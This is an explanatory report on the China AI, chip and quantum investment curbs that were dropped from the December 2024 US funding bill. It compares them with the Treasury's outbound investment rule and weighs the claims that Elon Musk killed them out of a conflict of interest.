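# The China AI and chip investment curbs dropped from the December 2024 US funding bill

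## What the investment curbs were and what they would have added to existing rules

In December 2024 the leaders of both parties in the US Congress agreed to limit American investment in Chinese companies that work on artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, quantum technology and a few other fields with military uses. They attached the limits to a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the federal government when Congress has not finished the yearly budget bills. The bill collapsed within days after Elon Musk and Donald Trump attacked it, and Congress passed a shorter one without the limits. A revised version of the limits became law on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

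The limits were called the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024 (the 2024 provision). They made up one title of a bill (the first funding bill) that ran to 1,547 pages, according to *CR First Draft Tough on CCP*, from the think tank American Action Forum. They would have changed less than it might seem, because the Treasury had already finished a rule covering much of the same ground, due to take effect about two weeks later.

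### Outbound investment and the older controls

Outbound investment is money that Americans put into companies or operations abroad, and the help that tends to come with it. A California venture capital firm makes an outbound investment when it buys a tenth of a chip designer in Shanghai, and so does an American manufacturer when it builds a plant in Shenzhen.

The United States had long regulated related activities. Export controls restrict goods and technology, so an American firm may need a licence to ship a certain chip to China, but those controls do not stop it from buying shares in a Chinese company that makes a similar one. Sanctions restrict dealings with named people and companies, whatever the business. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews a small share of foreign investments into the country, mostly mergers and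 acquisitions that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, describes at least two attempts to limit outbound investment before the 2024 provision. Some members had pressed for limits since 2016. In 2018, when Congress strengthened CFIUS, business pressure helped to dilute or remove the outbound parts of the bill, and Congress tightened export controls instead. In 2023 the Senate put a reporting requirement into its version of the yearly defence bill, but the final law left it out.

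In the preamble to its rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the U.S. Department of the Treasury justified limits by arguing that American investors often bring more than capital, including standing, management help, contacts with other investors and skilled staff, access to markets and easier access to further finance. It added that the Chinese government can direct companies to acquire technology and compel them to share it with the military and the security services. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, put it more bluntly in a speech his office published as *Cornyn Calls for Action on Outbound Investment* (2024): "We are feeding the hand that is preparing to bite us."

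The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that foreign firms could take any market share that American companies lost in China, so China would still be supplied but American companies would earn less. The US Chamber of Commerce accepted the idea of a programme but wanted it to be narrow and predictable. The Congressional Research Service noted that other opponents thought existing sanctions and export controls could deal with the risk.

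The warning about foreign rivals is weaker when a Chinese company wants an American investor's name and contacts than when it wants only money, which other investors could supply. The Treasury aimed its rule at the first kind of investment and mostly left ordinary purchases of listed shares alone. It was hard to know how much investment fell into each group. In December 2024, one of the research service's open questions for Congress was still how much the government could learn about American investment in China without requiring investors to report it.

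### The rule that was already on its way

On 9 August 2023 President Joe Biden acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14105, which declared a national emergency over the development of sensitive technologies by "countries of concern". The order rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring an emergency. Biden named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern, and he named three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI. He told the Treasury to ban investments that posed an acute threat and to require reports of less dangerous ones.

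The Treasury asked for comments on an outline the same day and received 60 letters. It published a full proposal in June 2024, received more than 40 further letters, and issued the final rule that October. The resulting Outbound Investment Security Program (the Treasury programme) was to start on 2 January 2025, whatever Congress did. The first funding bill appeared on 17 December, 16 days before that date.

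The programme differs from CFIUS in that investors have to determine for themselves whether the rule covers a deal, and no committee reviews it first, as Gibson Dunn's guide *Much Ado About Outbound* explains. Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) noted that investors could not ask the Treasury for an advisory opinion. Under the regulations (31 CFR Part 850, in U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, 2024), an investor who fails to make "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" may be treated as having had reason to know what the inquiry would have revealed.

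### Sectors or named companies

Members of Congress who wanted a statute disagreed about whether it should target technologies or companies. Under H.R. 6349, the *Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act*, the president would publish a list of technology categories and then ban American activity involving them by regulation. The rival bill, H.R. 760, would have the government sanction particular Chinese firms and bar Americans from investing in them.

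A technology rule covers companies that US officials have never heard of, which matters in a field full of start-ups, but investors must find out for themselves what each company builds and how. A list of names is simple to obey and can cover publicly traded shares as easily as private stakes. However, officials must identify a company before they can list it, and its owners can move the work to a new one. Some experts had told Congress that it could combine the two approaches by adding sanctions to a technology rule, to reach publicly traded shares and companies already under other US restrictions.

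The *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a draft dated 16 December 2024, has three parts: sanctions, investment rules, and securities. The table of contents of the first funding bill (U.S. Congress, 2024), from a day later, lists the same three.

The draft's sanctions part let the president freeze the American property of Chinese companies with "significant operations" in defence or surveillance technology. The investment part followed the sector design and the Treasury rule. The securities part contained the only ban that the draft required the government to impose. It said the president "shall" issue rules that, after a year, forbid Americans to knowingly hold securities of companies on an existing Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial firms, with waivers possible for individual companies.

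### Whom and what the investment part covered

The most detailed part of the text covers investment. It appears in the first funding bill, U.S. Congress' *Further Continuing Appropriations and Disaster Relief Supplemental Appropriations Act* (2024), and would have added a new title to the Defense Production Act of 1950.

A covered foreign person, meaning someone whose ties to China bring an investment under the rules, could be any of the following:

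- a company with its registration or main place of business in China, Hong Kong or Macau
- a member of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party
- anyone under the direction or control of the Chinese state or of a person in the first two groups
- a company in which such owners together hold 50 percent or more.

The Treasury rule goes further in one respect by also covering a company outside China that holds a stake or board seat in a Chinese chip, AI or quantum business and either gets more than half of its revenue or profit from that business or spends more than half of its money through it.

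Covered transactions included buying shares or rights to shares, making loans that convert into shares or give the lender a say in management, forming a joint venture, and building or leasing operations in China that would create a covered company. They also included deals that an American executive at a foreign fund directed the fund to make, and investments by Americans in funds they knew planned to make such deals.

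The curbs had wide exceptions. Americans could have bought any security traded on an exchange or over the counter, in any country, and held mutual funds registered with the US securities regulator. Passive investors in a private fund would have been exempt if they committed no more than $2 million, or if they had a binding promise that the fund would not use their money for covered deals. Banks could have continued clearing payments and underwriting. An American parent company could have sent money to its own subsidiary in China, within limits to be set by regulation, and supported work the subsidiary was already doing before 2 January 2025. This last exception would have mattered most to manufacturers with Chinese plants, such as Tesla.

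Under the bill's exemption for traded securities and its separate securities provisions, Americans could still have bought the listed shares of a Chinese chip maker unless the company was on the military-industrial list.

### The two lists of technology

The text sorted technologies into two tiers. Investment in prohibited technologies could be banned, while for notifiable technologies the text allowed only a reporting requirement. For AI, the tier depended partly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The table compares the main entries with the Treasury rule.

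| What the Chinese company works on | 2024 provision | Treasury rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI, by training compute | Notifiable above 10²³ operations, prohibited tier from 10²⁵ | Notifiable above 10²³, prohibited above 10²⁵ |
| AI trained mainly on biological sequence data | No separate threshold | Prohibited above 10²⁴ |
| AI models that use chips at or above the export-control level (3A090) | Prohibited tier at any amount of compute | No such test |
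| AI models for use by the Chinese government | Prohibited tier | Prohibited for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use |
| Advanced chips, chip-making equipment, chip-design software | Prohibited tier | Prohibited |
| Other chips | Notifiable | Notifiable |
| Quantum computers and their critical components | Prohibited tier | Prohibited |
| Supercomputers of 100 petaflops or more (double precision) in a set volume | Prohibited tier | Prohibited |
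| Hypersonic systems | Prohibited tier | Not covered |

Much of the wording on chips and quantum technology is the same in both columns. "Advanced" chips include logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below and flash memory with 128 layers or more.

The additions are few, but some are broad. Hypersonics (very fast missiles and aircraft) were outside the three sectors covered by Biden's order. The hypersonics entry also included materials and components "capable of sustainable operations above 1,000 degrees Celsius", which, read literally, could include parts for an industrial furnace. For AI, the prohibited tier included any model that would "rely upon or utilize" chips described in 3A090, the entry for the most powerful AI chips in the American export-control list. This test had no lower limit, so even a small model could qualify.

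In other respects the Treasury rule was stricter. Besides having the lower threshold for biological data, if the Chinese company is on certain government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, the rule prohibits deals that would otherwise only require notification. The investment part of the 2024 provision had no equivalent.

### What the Treasury could do and what it had to do

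The opening section of the investment part allowed, but did not require, the Treasury Secretary to prohibit Americans from knowingly investing in a prohibited technology. It did require the Treasury to issue reporting regulations within 450 days. Under those regulations, Americans would have had to report any deal in either tier that the Treasury had not banned, no later than 30 days after completion. Had the bill become law on 20 December 2024, the regulations would have been due in mid-March 2026. Until then, investors would have followed the Treasury programme, which the bill left in place, so little would have changed for them at first.

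Some of the later changes would have helped investors. Any regulations imposing a ban would have had to include a confidential process for asking whether a deal was covered and getting a non-binding answer. Nixon Peabody had found that the Treasury rule lacked such a process. The Treasury would also have had to choose the least burdensome effective rules and carry the burden of proof in any enforcement case. It could have published a database of covered Chinese companies, but investors could not have treated a company's absence from it as clearance.

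The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, and the Treasury could have forced the investor to sell a prohibited stake. The Treasury rule has the same civil maximum, with the $250,000 adjusted for inflation. It also carries criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations, which the investment part of the 2024 provision did not include.

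### One start-up under both sets of rules

Suppose an American venture fund pays $10 million for shares in a private Chinese start-up. The start-up has no military or government customers, is not on any American blacklist, rents its computing power and trains its model on ordinary text. Training takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 30 times the reporting threshold and three-tenths of the 10²⁵ operations at which compute alone puts a model in the prohibited tier.

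Under the 2024 provision, if the start-up used chips below the 3A090 level, the deal would be notifiable, meaning the fund could go ahead but would have to report it within 30 days of completion. If the start-up trained the same model on chips that met the 3A090 level, the model would fall in the prohibited tier, and the Treasury could ban the deal. Unless it did, the fund would still only have to report the deal.

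The Treasury rule requires the fund to report both versions of the deal, regardless of the chips used. If the start-up had trained mainly on biological sequences, however, its 3 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed the special limit of 10²⁴ for such data, and the rule would prohibit the investment. With the weaker chips, the 2024 provision would only have required the fund to report it.

Under either text, a violation could cost the fund up to $20 million, twice the value of the deal, whether the fund failed to report a deal or made a forbidden purchase.

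The chip test would have tied investment policy to export policy. American rules already restricted sales of 3A090 chips to China, so a start-up that used them had probably bought them before the controls took effect, obtained them in breach of the controls, or rented them in a data centre abroad. Congress would have let the Treasury cut off American investment in such companies without having to show how the companies got access to the chips.

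### What a statute adds to an executive order

Biden's executive order depended on an emergency that he had to renew each year, as he did in August 2024, and a successor could end the order. When Congress took up a revised version of the curbs in 2025, Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) described a consensus in both parties that the restrictions should rest on a statute and not on "executive action alone".

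The 2024 provision would have made the curbs only partly permanent. It made reporting mandatory but left the bans to the Treasury's judgement. Under the draft of 16 December, the whole act would also have lapsed on the day the Secretary of Commerce removed China from the department's list of foreign adversaries, so a president could have ended the limits without a vote in Congress.

The draft authorised $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years and made it easier to hire staff. It assigned the money to the Treasury, not to the Commerce Department as American Action Forum reported. The Treasury could pass some of it to Commerce for outreach to affected companies. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

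The statute would also have given the Treasury and Congress different powers over which technologies were covered. The Treasury could have adjusted the technical thresholds in both lists and added or removed categories of notifiable technology. It could not have changed the categories in the prohibited list, but would have reported regularly to Congress on whether to change them. Congress would have added hypersonics to the rules, and only Congress could have taken it off the prohibited list.

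The sanctions provisions mainly made an existing power explicit. A president could already use IEEPA against Chinese companies after declaring an emergency, and American Action Forum described the bill as reaffirming that authority. The draft applied the power to two sectors, defence and surveillance technology. It also required the Treasury to report every year whether each company on its military-industrial list met the test for sanctions, so the committees in charge would at least have been able to see a decision not to sanction one.

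## How the curbs entered the December 2024 funding bill and were dropped

A measure like the 2024 provision rarely becomes law as a standalone bill. Party leaders decide what each chamber votes on, and a committee chairman who dislikes a bill can hold it back for a whole Congress. Time is also short. Cornyn (2024), in *118th Congress*, complained on 20 December that the Senate had met on only 116 days in 2024. Every bill that the majority leader had not scheduled was about to lapse.

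Supporters therefore try to attach such a measure to a bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, such as a continuing resolution or the annual defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA). Members must accept or reject the whole text, so the attached measure, called a rider, needs no separate vote. But negotiators can drop a rider over an unrelated dispute, and if the main bill fails, the rider fails with it. In December 2024 the curbs were dropped from the defence bill, reportedly because of a dispute over transgender health care, and then failed again when the funding bill collapsed.

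### From the defence bill to the funding bill

In 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 for a reporting requirement, but House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, kept it out of that year's defence law. He told several committee chairmen to settle their differences by early 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Investment Curbs Dropped From Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023). The argument lasted much longer. Financial Services Committee chairman Patrick McHenry preferred tougher sanctions to screening investments in advance, and Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul opposed him.

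By December 2024 Johnson himself was pressing for the curbs, as was Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate. This time Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, kept them out of the new defence bill, Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill* (2024) reported on 9 December. Two days later Semafor's *Restrictions on US investment in China may find spot in upcoming funding bill* (2024) reported that he did so because he opposed the defence bill's limits on transgender health care. The explanation baffled backers of the curbs. Jeffries may not have wanted to give Democrats another reason to vote for a bill he disliked, but his office said only that "everyone remains at the table".

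EY's *What to expect in Washington (December 18)* (2024), a newsletter from the accounting firm, blamed McHenry instead. He had resisted the measure for most of that Congress. But Cornyn, who had sponsored the 2023 amendment, told the Senate on 10 December that "one person is standing in the way", and he named Jeffries. Cornyn (2024) also said in *China* that Jeffries had since returned to the talks. As a Republican, Cornyn had reason to blame a Democrat, but Semafor's reporting supports his account. Semafor also reported that Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, lobbied Jeffries's office that weekend to let the curbs into the funding bill.

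Cornyn made the supporters' case again on 16 December, the day before the first funding bill appeared. In his speech *Outbound Investment Transparency* (2024), he said he did not mind Americans opening another Starbucks in China, but objected to them funding technology with military uses when Xi Jinping had ordered the Chinese military to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027. He also thought it foolish to subsidise chip making at home while American investors helped the same industry grow in China. He cited estimates that Americans held $2.3 trillion in Chinese companies at the end of 2020, including $221 billion in AI. Those are market values, so they presumably include a good deal of listed stock, which the 2024 provision would mostly not have covered.

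Cornyn said Johnson and Schumer had promised to put the curbs into the year-end package, and they did. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican on the Financial Services Committee, and Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina reportedly negotiated the final wording. Earlier versions had made sanctions mandatory, but the compromise let the president decide whether to impose them.

### From release to signature, 17 to 21 December

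Congressional leaders released the first funding bill on the evening of 17 December, three days before funding ran out. It would have kept the government open until 14 March 2025 and provided about $100 billion in disaster aid and $10 billion for farmers. Some Republicans immediately complained about concessions to Democrats. Others were angry that Johnson had included a trade programme for Haiti but not a similar one for Africa.

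Musk also began posting against the bill on his platform, X, that evening and continued throughout Wednesday. He held no government office yet, but Trump had chosen him and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an advisory group on cutting spending. Johnson defended the bill on Fox News as "clearing the decks" for Trump, and House leaders hoped to pass it as early as that night. Late in the afternoon, Trump and Vice President-elect JD Vance issued a joint statement against it. House leaders then called off the evening's votes (Picon, 2024, *Stopgap funding chaos imperils environmental riders*), and Vance came to the Capitol to meet Johnson. Johnson withdrew the bill without a vote.

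On Thursday Republicans meeting in Johnson's office agreed on a second bill. The news surprised House Democrats, according to E&E News' *House Republicans strike year-end spending deal*. The bill kept the disaster and farm aid, left out the curbs, and suspended the debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing, until 30 January 2027. Trump called it "a very good Deal". Johnson brought it up under a procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so it needed 273 of the 409 yes-or-no votes cast that evening, and it got 174. Thirty-eight Republicans voted against it and two Democrats voted for it, according to the party totals in House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of December 19, 2024* (2024).

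The third bill, on Friday, was almost the same as the second but without the debt limit provision. The House passed it 366 to 34, with 196 votes from Democrats and 170 from Republicans. The Senate passed it 85 to 11 just after the midnight deadline, and Biden signed it on Saturday 21 December.

| | First bill | Second bill | Third bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | H.R. 10445 | H.R. 10515 | H.R. 10545 |
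| Who agreed on it | Leaders of both parties in both chambers | House Republicans | House Republicans, then passed with Democratic votes |
| China investment curbs | Yes | No | No |
| Debt limit | Unchanged | Suspended to January 2027 | Unchanged |
| Result | Withdrawn 18–19 December | Failed in the House, 174–235 | Became law 21 December |

### What Musk and Trump objected to

Musk attacked the bill mainly for its cost and size. He called it "one of the worst bills ever written" and wrote that anyone who voted for it "deserves to be voted out in 2 years!" Some of his complaints were wrong. For example, he amplified a claim that the bill spent $3 billion on a football stadium in Washington, when it only transferred the land to the city (Megerian 2024, *Trump brings chaos back to Washington*). He seems to have made much the same argument in private. Johnson said that he had exchanged texts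 with Musk and Ramaswamy and that they had replied, "we don't like the spending" (Washington Examiner 2024).

Trump had a different priority, which was to deal with the debt limit before he took office. An earlier law had suspended the limit only until 1 January 2025, and the Treasury could probably put off the consequences until the middle of the year, so the fight would have come early in his presidency. He and Vance wrote that "we'd rather do it on Biden's watch". They also wanted a "streamlined" bill that kept the farm and disaster aid but did not give Schumer everything he wanted. They objected to what they called "sweetheart provisions for government censors and for Liz Cheney", apparently meaning language that might have shielded the records of the House committee on the 6 January attack. Botros (2024) noted in *Elon Musk spent the day bashing a spending package* that Musk wanted no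 bills passed before the inauguration, while Trump wanted everything settled by then.

Neither Musk nor Trump is known to have mentioned the China provision. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Musk's posts did not mention it, and the Washington Post opinion column *Trump and Musk let China off the hook* (2024) noted that it was not among the items he had called "criminal" or "insane". The Trump-Vance statement, which EY's *What to expect in Washington (December 20)* (2024) quoted at length, dealt with the debt limit, Schumer, Cheney, and farm and disaster aid.

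### What else fell out

The enacted bill ran to 118 pages. Besides the curbs, Congress lost or gave up many unrelated measures, including these from the lists in Ma (2024), in *The spending bill that averted a shutdown*, and Axios (2024):

- a 3.8 percent pay rise for members of Congress, their first since 2009
- price disclosure and other rules for pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that stand between drug makers and insurers
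- a crackdown on "junk fees" for tickets and hotels
- a bill against deepfake pornography, with a 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove reported material
- funding for research into childhood cancer
- repayment of stolen food stamp benefits
- measures to secure chip supply chains and protect American telecoms networks from China.

The Senate passed the dropped stadium land transfer as a separate bill. EY also listed money to rebuild Baltimore's Key Bridge as dropped, but the final law included it.

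### Three meanings of "killed"

The statement that Musk killed the curbs can mean that he helped defeat the bill that contained them, that he asked for their removal, or that they would have become law without him.

People on both sides agree that Musk helped to bring down the bill. Barr, who had negotiated the China language, said his phone was "ringing off the hook" with calls from constituents who had read posts by Musk and Ramaswamy. In the House debate on 20 December, printed in Congressional Record's *American Relief Act, 2025* (2024), DeLauro blamed Musk for the collapse, and Dan Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, praised the DOGE team for helping to shrink the bill. But conservatives such as Chip Roy of Texas had also attacked the bill early, and Johnson was still defending it on Wednesday morning, after Musk's first posts. The leaders cancelled the votes only after Trump came out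 against it. WHYY (2024) reported that Trump told NBC News he had spoken to Musk before the first posts and said Musk could put out a statement if he agreed. That account suited Trump at a time when Democrats were joking about a Musk presidency.

No public evidence shows that Musk asked anyone to remove the curbs, though he could have done so privately. DeLauro alleged that House Republicans had pulled them at his "behest", but she cited his business interests rather than a request. In public, he and Ramaswamy demanded a "clean" bill without the riders that Democrats supported. Such a bill would have excluded the curbs whether or not either man knew about them.

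Johnson and his Republican colleagues chose what went into the later bills. They settled the second bill in his office, and he asked for a show of hands at a lunchtime meeting on Friday before going ahead with the third, according to WHYY's *Government shutdown is averted just after deadline* (2024). Trump also had a say. In remarks after the vote, published by the Office of Speaker Johnson (2024), Johnson said he had been in "constant contact" with Trump and had spoken with him about 45 minutes earlier. He said he had also talked to Musk that evening about how hard the speaker's job was.

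The contents of the third bill suggest that the Republicans were excluding new policy in general and did not single out China. All five sections under "Other Matters" only extend existing laws, such as a temporary order on fentanyl-related drugs. The Republicans dropped new policies even when both parties supported them. Tom Cole, the Republican who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said that everything his committee had negotiated was still in the bill, and he told the sponsors of other measures to bring them to the floor separately: "Don't try to catch a ride with us right at the end." Cornyn made a similar complaint that day, denouncing the first bill as a "cramnibus" that nobody would have had time to read, even though it contained the curbs he wanted.

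It is harder to judge whether the curbs would have become law without Musk. They had a good chance on 17 December, when the leaders of both parties in both chambers supported the bill. If Johnson had brought it up under the two-thirds procedure, with the same turnout as on Friday and 196 Democratic votes, he would have needed about 71 Republicans. The third bill got 170 Republican votes. Some of those Republicans would surely have opposed the longer bill, but it could have passed without many of them.

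The main reason to doubt how much Musk's campaign mattered is that Trump had his own reason for reopening the deal. His primary reason was the debt limit, according to Semafor's *Congress steers away from a damaging shutdown* (2024), and he would have had it even if Musk had posted nothing. Without Musk's campaign, Trump might have spoken up later, or more Republicans might have resisted him, but that is guesswork.

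The curbs could still have passed after the first bill was lost. Johnson, who had worked for months to pass them, could have put them into either of the later bills. The Democrats, whose votes Johnson needed, could have refused to support the third bill without them. With hours left before a shutdown, no Democrat voted against it. DeLauro, who had spoken against the bill in the debate and called the loss of the curbs "maddening", voted for it, as did Barr and McCaul.

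## The charge that Elon Musk had a conflict of interest

On 20 December 2024, shortly before Congress passed the third bill, Rosa DeLauro wrote to the leaders of both parties that Musk might have wrecked the first bill to protect his investments in China. Other Democrats and some journalists said that he had. Their charge conflates a conflict of interest, a corrupt motive and a breach of the law, which need different evidence.

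### Conflict, motive and law

A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could sway how they use public influence. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest when the company's case comes before her, even if she rules fairly. If she rules for the company to raise the value of her shares, she also has a corrupt motive. Whether she has broken the law depends on the rules for judges, which may require her to step aside regardless of her motives.

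The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of the criminal code, forbids executive branch officers and employees to take part in particular matters that affect their own finances. It also covers "special government employees", who work for the government for up to 130 days a year. Musk became one after Trump took office, but section 208 did not apply to him in December 2024 because he held no government post. Trump had only announced that Musk would help lead DOGE, which Fortune (2024) described as a "nongovernmental task force". Even an official might have been free to attack the bill, since the regulations under section 208 exclude broad policies that affect large and varied groups, though the investment curbs on their own would be a closer case.

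Other rules barely constrained Musk either. People paid to lobby for a client or employer must register under lobbying law, but the law exempts statements to the general public, such as posts on X. The law on presidential transitions calls for an ethics plan for the transition team, but it is unclear whether Musk belonged to that team, and breaking such a plan is not in itself a crime. DeLauro did not accuse him of breaking any particular law.

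Business owners may lobby against bills that would cost them money, and they often do, but the president-elect had also picked Musk to advise on federal spending. Members of Congress could therefore take his posts about a spending bill as a guide to what the next administration wanted. When Trump picked him, Fortune (2024) compared him with J. Peter Grace, the chemicals magnate whom Ronald Reagan chose in 1982 to lead a similar effort, and noted that Grace had fewer conflicts of interest. Some of Musk's power was private, since he owned X and threatened to back challengers against Republicans who voted for the bill. But his role under Trump made those threats more credible, and that role is enough to raise the question of a conflict of interest.

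### The accusations and Musk's reply

In her letter, which her office published as *DeLauro in Letter to Congressional Leadership* (2024), DeLauro wrote that Musk "may have sought to upend" the agreement to remove the curbs. Further down she dropped the "may" and wrote that House Republicans had acted at his behest. She cited no message or witness, and argued from his interests:

- Tesla's Shanghai plant, its largest, had made about half of the company's cars over the past year.
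- Nearly a quarter of Tesla's revenue in 2023 came from cars made there.
- In May 2024 Tesla had started work on a $200 million battery factory down the street.
- Tesla was waiting for the Chinese government to approve its "Full Self-Driving" software.
- Musk owned 13 percent of Tesla, a stake worth more than $100 billion and over a quarter of his wealth.

The revenue figure is slightly off. The article DeLauro cited for it gives 22.5 percent, which is the share of revenue from China, not from all cars built in Shanghai, some of which Tesla exports.

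Jim McGovern, a Massachusetts Democrat, alleged on X that Musk had opposed the bill because of the curbs, according to The Washington Post. He argued that Musk was building big factories in China and wanted to build an AI data centre, according to a newsletter by the historian Heather Cox Richardson reprinted in Angry Bear's *What Was Passed by Congress Favors One Person Over the United States*.

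Richardson had drawn on an article in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine. In it, Dayen (2024) wrote that the first funding bill would have made it harder for Musk to build Tesla plants in Shanghai. Robert Kuttner, the magazine's co-editor, then called the curbs "Musk's real reason".

In January 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that Musk had killed the curbs along with the spending package. It quoted Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute think tank, who accused Musk of being "a reliable voice for the Chinese Communist Party" on subjects such as Taiwan and the Uyghurs (excerpted in Joe.My.God., *Musk Has Already Influenced Policy To Benefit Himself*, 2025). Sobolik's complaint about Musk's record is serious, but it is not evidence of what Musk was doing on 18 December.

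Musk responded by calling DeLauro an "awful creature" and saying Congress should expel her. He also posted an AI-generated picture of her as a monster, with the comment "swamp creatures are real", according to Mediaite's *House Dem Accuses Musk of Killing Initial Spending Deal*. He is not known to have addressed her point about the curbs. Tesla did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Republican leaders do not appear to have answered the letter in public.

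The strong form of the charge is true only if the curbs threatened Musk's interests, he knew about them, his campaign against the first bill removed them, and he campaigned because of them. His part in removing them is the best documented of these points. He helped to bring down the first bill, but Trump's opposition also mattered, and Johnson and his colleagues chose to leave the curbs out of the later bills.

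### Cars and batteries

Neither the Treasury nor a court had to interpret the 2024 provision, so any account of how it would have applied to Tesla is an inference from its wording.

The rules applied only to investments connected with a listed technology, and the lists in the text that Congress published include neither cars nor batteries. If Tesla had set up a new Chinese company to build a second car plant, that company would have counted as a covered foreign person because of where it was registered, but Tesla would not have had to ask permission or file a report. Dayen's claim about factories in Shanghai is therefore wrong, at least for factories that make cars. He also suggested that Musk might one day want battery and solar panel factories in China, but solar panels are not on the lists either.

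DeLauro was more careful about batteries, writing only that supporters of investment screening had argued for including large ones, and citing an earlier bill, the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023. The Washington Times misread this and reported that the provision would have screened battery production. The Shanghai battery factory was nearly finished anyway. Musk said on Tesla's earnings call in late January 2025 that it was starting operation, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025).

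### Driving software

The curbs could have affected Tesla's AI work. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Tesla was planning to train its driving software in China. Musk explained why on the January call. China did not let Tesla send its training videos out of the country, and the United States restricted AI training in China, which left Tesla "in a bind", according to Semafor's *Tesla ‘in a bind’ over China plans as earnings disappoint* (2025).

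Suppose Tesla had leased a data centre in Shanghai and its Chinese subsidiary had begun training driving software there in mid-2025. The subsidiary would have been a covered foreign person, even though an American company owns it. If it used chips at or above the 3A090 level, its models would have been in the prohibited tier regardless of size. Leasing the data centre would then have been a covered transaction, because the definition includes developing operations in China that lead a company there to work on a prohibited technology for the first time.

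Tesla might still have avoided the curbs under the exception for dealings between a parent company and its subsidiary, whose wording is ambiguous. It exempts "an intracompany transfer of funds" to a subsidiary in China "or" another transaction that supports work the curbs did not cover or maintains work begun before 2 January 2025. If those conditions apply only to the other transactions, Tesla could have sent its subsidiary money for anything, including AI. If they also apply to transfers of funds, the exception would have protected the car and battery plants but not a new AI project. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, since the first would have let an American company pay for any banned work in China through a subsidiary. The text left the Treasury to define such transfers.

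If the exception did not apply, the Treasury could have banned the project or required only a report on it. Trump's appointee as Treasury Secretary would have made that choice.

### How much the Treasury rule already covered

The Treasury rule did not depend on the bill. It already covered new AI work by American-owned companies in China, with a similar exception for their existing operations. JD Supra's *Final Rule Implementing U.S. Outbound Investments Restrictions Goes into Effect* sets out the rule's AI categories, which depend on compute and intended use. The table compares the two texts for Tesla, using the stricter reading of the exception.

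| New Tesla activity in China | 2024 provision | Treasury rule |
|---|---|---|
| Making cars or batteries | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI training on 3A090 chips, 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations | Treasury could ban it | Tesla must report it |
| AI training on weaker chips, 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations | Tesla must report some deals | Tesla must report it |
| AI training above 10²⁵ operations | Treasury could ban it | Banned |

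For work with weaker chips, the 2024 provision would have required a report if Tesla had created a new company, for example, but not if it had leased a building for an existing one. Nvidia's H100 is above the 3A090 level. A thousand of them running at about 40 percent of their top speed would pass 10²³ operations in three days and reach 10²⁵ in nine or ten months. If Tesla had trained a model on such a cluster for a month, it would have used about 10²⁴ operations. The Treasury rule would have required a report for that project, while the 2024 provision would also have let the government stop it.

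Smaller models could also have come under both texts. Each required reports on AI intended for "control of robotic systems", with no minimum amount of compute. That would clearly include software for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, if Tesla ever developed it in China, but it is debatable whether it would include software for self-driving cars.

For Tesla, the 2024 provision would mainly have added the chip test. Even that might have changed little, because American export controls already made it hard to get such chips into China. Musk complained about American limits on AI training there after Congress had dropped the curbs, so he must have meant other rules, presumably the export controls.

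A better argument that the provision mattered to Musk is that Trump would soon be able to revoke the executive order behind the Treasury rule, but not a statute. If Musk expected to have influence with Trump, he had more to fear from a statute. In March 2025, NOTUS's *Republican China Hawks Say the Next Government Funding Bill Won’t Have China* reported that many of the dropped China provisions "would have negatively affected Musk's businesses", but did not explain how. The investment curbs would have harmed only his possible AI projects, and the Treasury rule would have imposed most of the burden on those anyway.

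### Goodwill in Beijing

Musk could have gained from the defeat of the curbs even if they did not apply to Tesla, because the company depended on decisions by the Chinese government. DeLauro pointed out that Li Qiang, now China's premier, had helped to rush the construction of the Shanghai plant when he ran the city's Communist Party. Musk met Li in April 2024 and said Tesla was willing to "further deepen cooperation with China". On 19 January 2025, the day before Trump's inauguration, Musk met Vice-President Han Zheng and offered to deepen Tesla's investment in China, according to a Chinese statement quoted in Fortune (2025).

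The Chinese authorities could hold back Tesla's driving software. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, noted reports that the software's launch in 2025 had been delayed, possibly as a bargaining chip in trade talks with Washington. An executive in Musk's position has reason to avoid offending Beijing and to be seen as useful there. This is a more plausible explanation of his interest in the curbs than the one about factories, but it is harder to test. No public evidence shows that a Chinese official raised the provision with him, or that Tesla got anything in return for the provision's defeat.

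### What Musk knew

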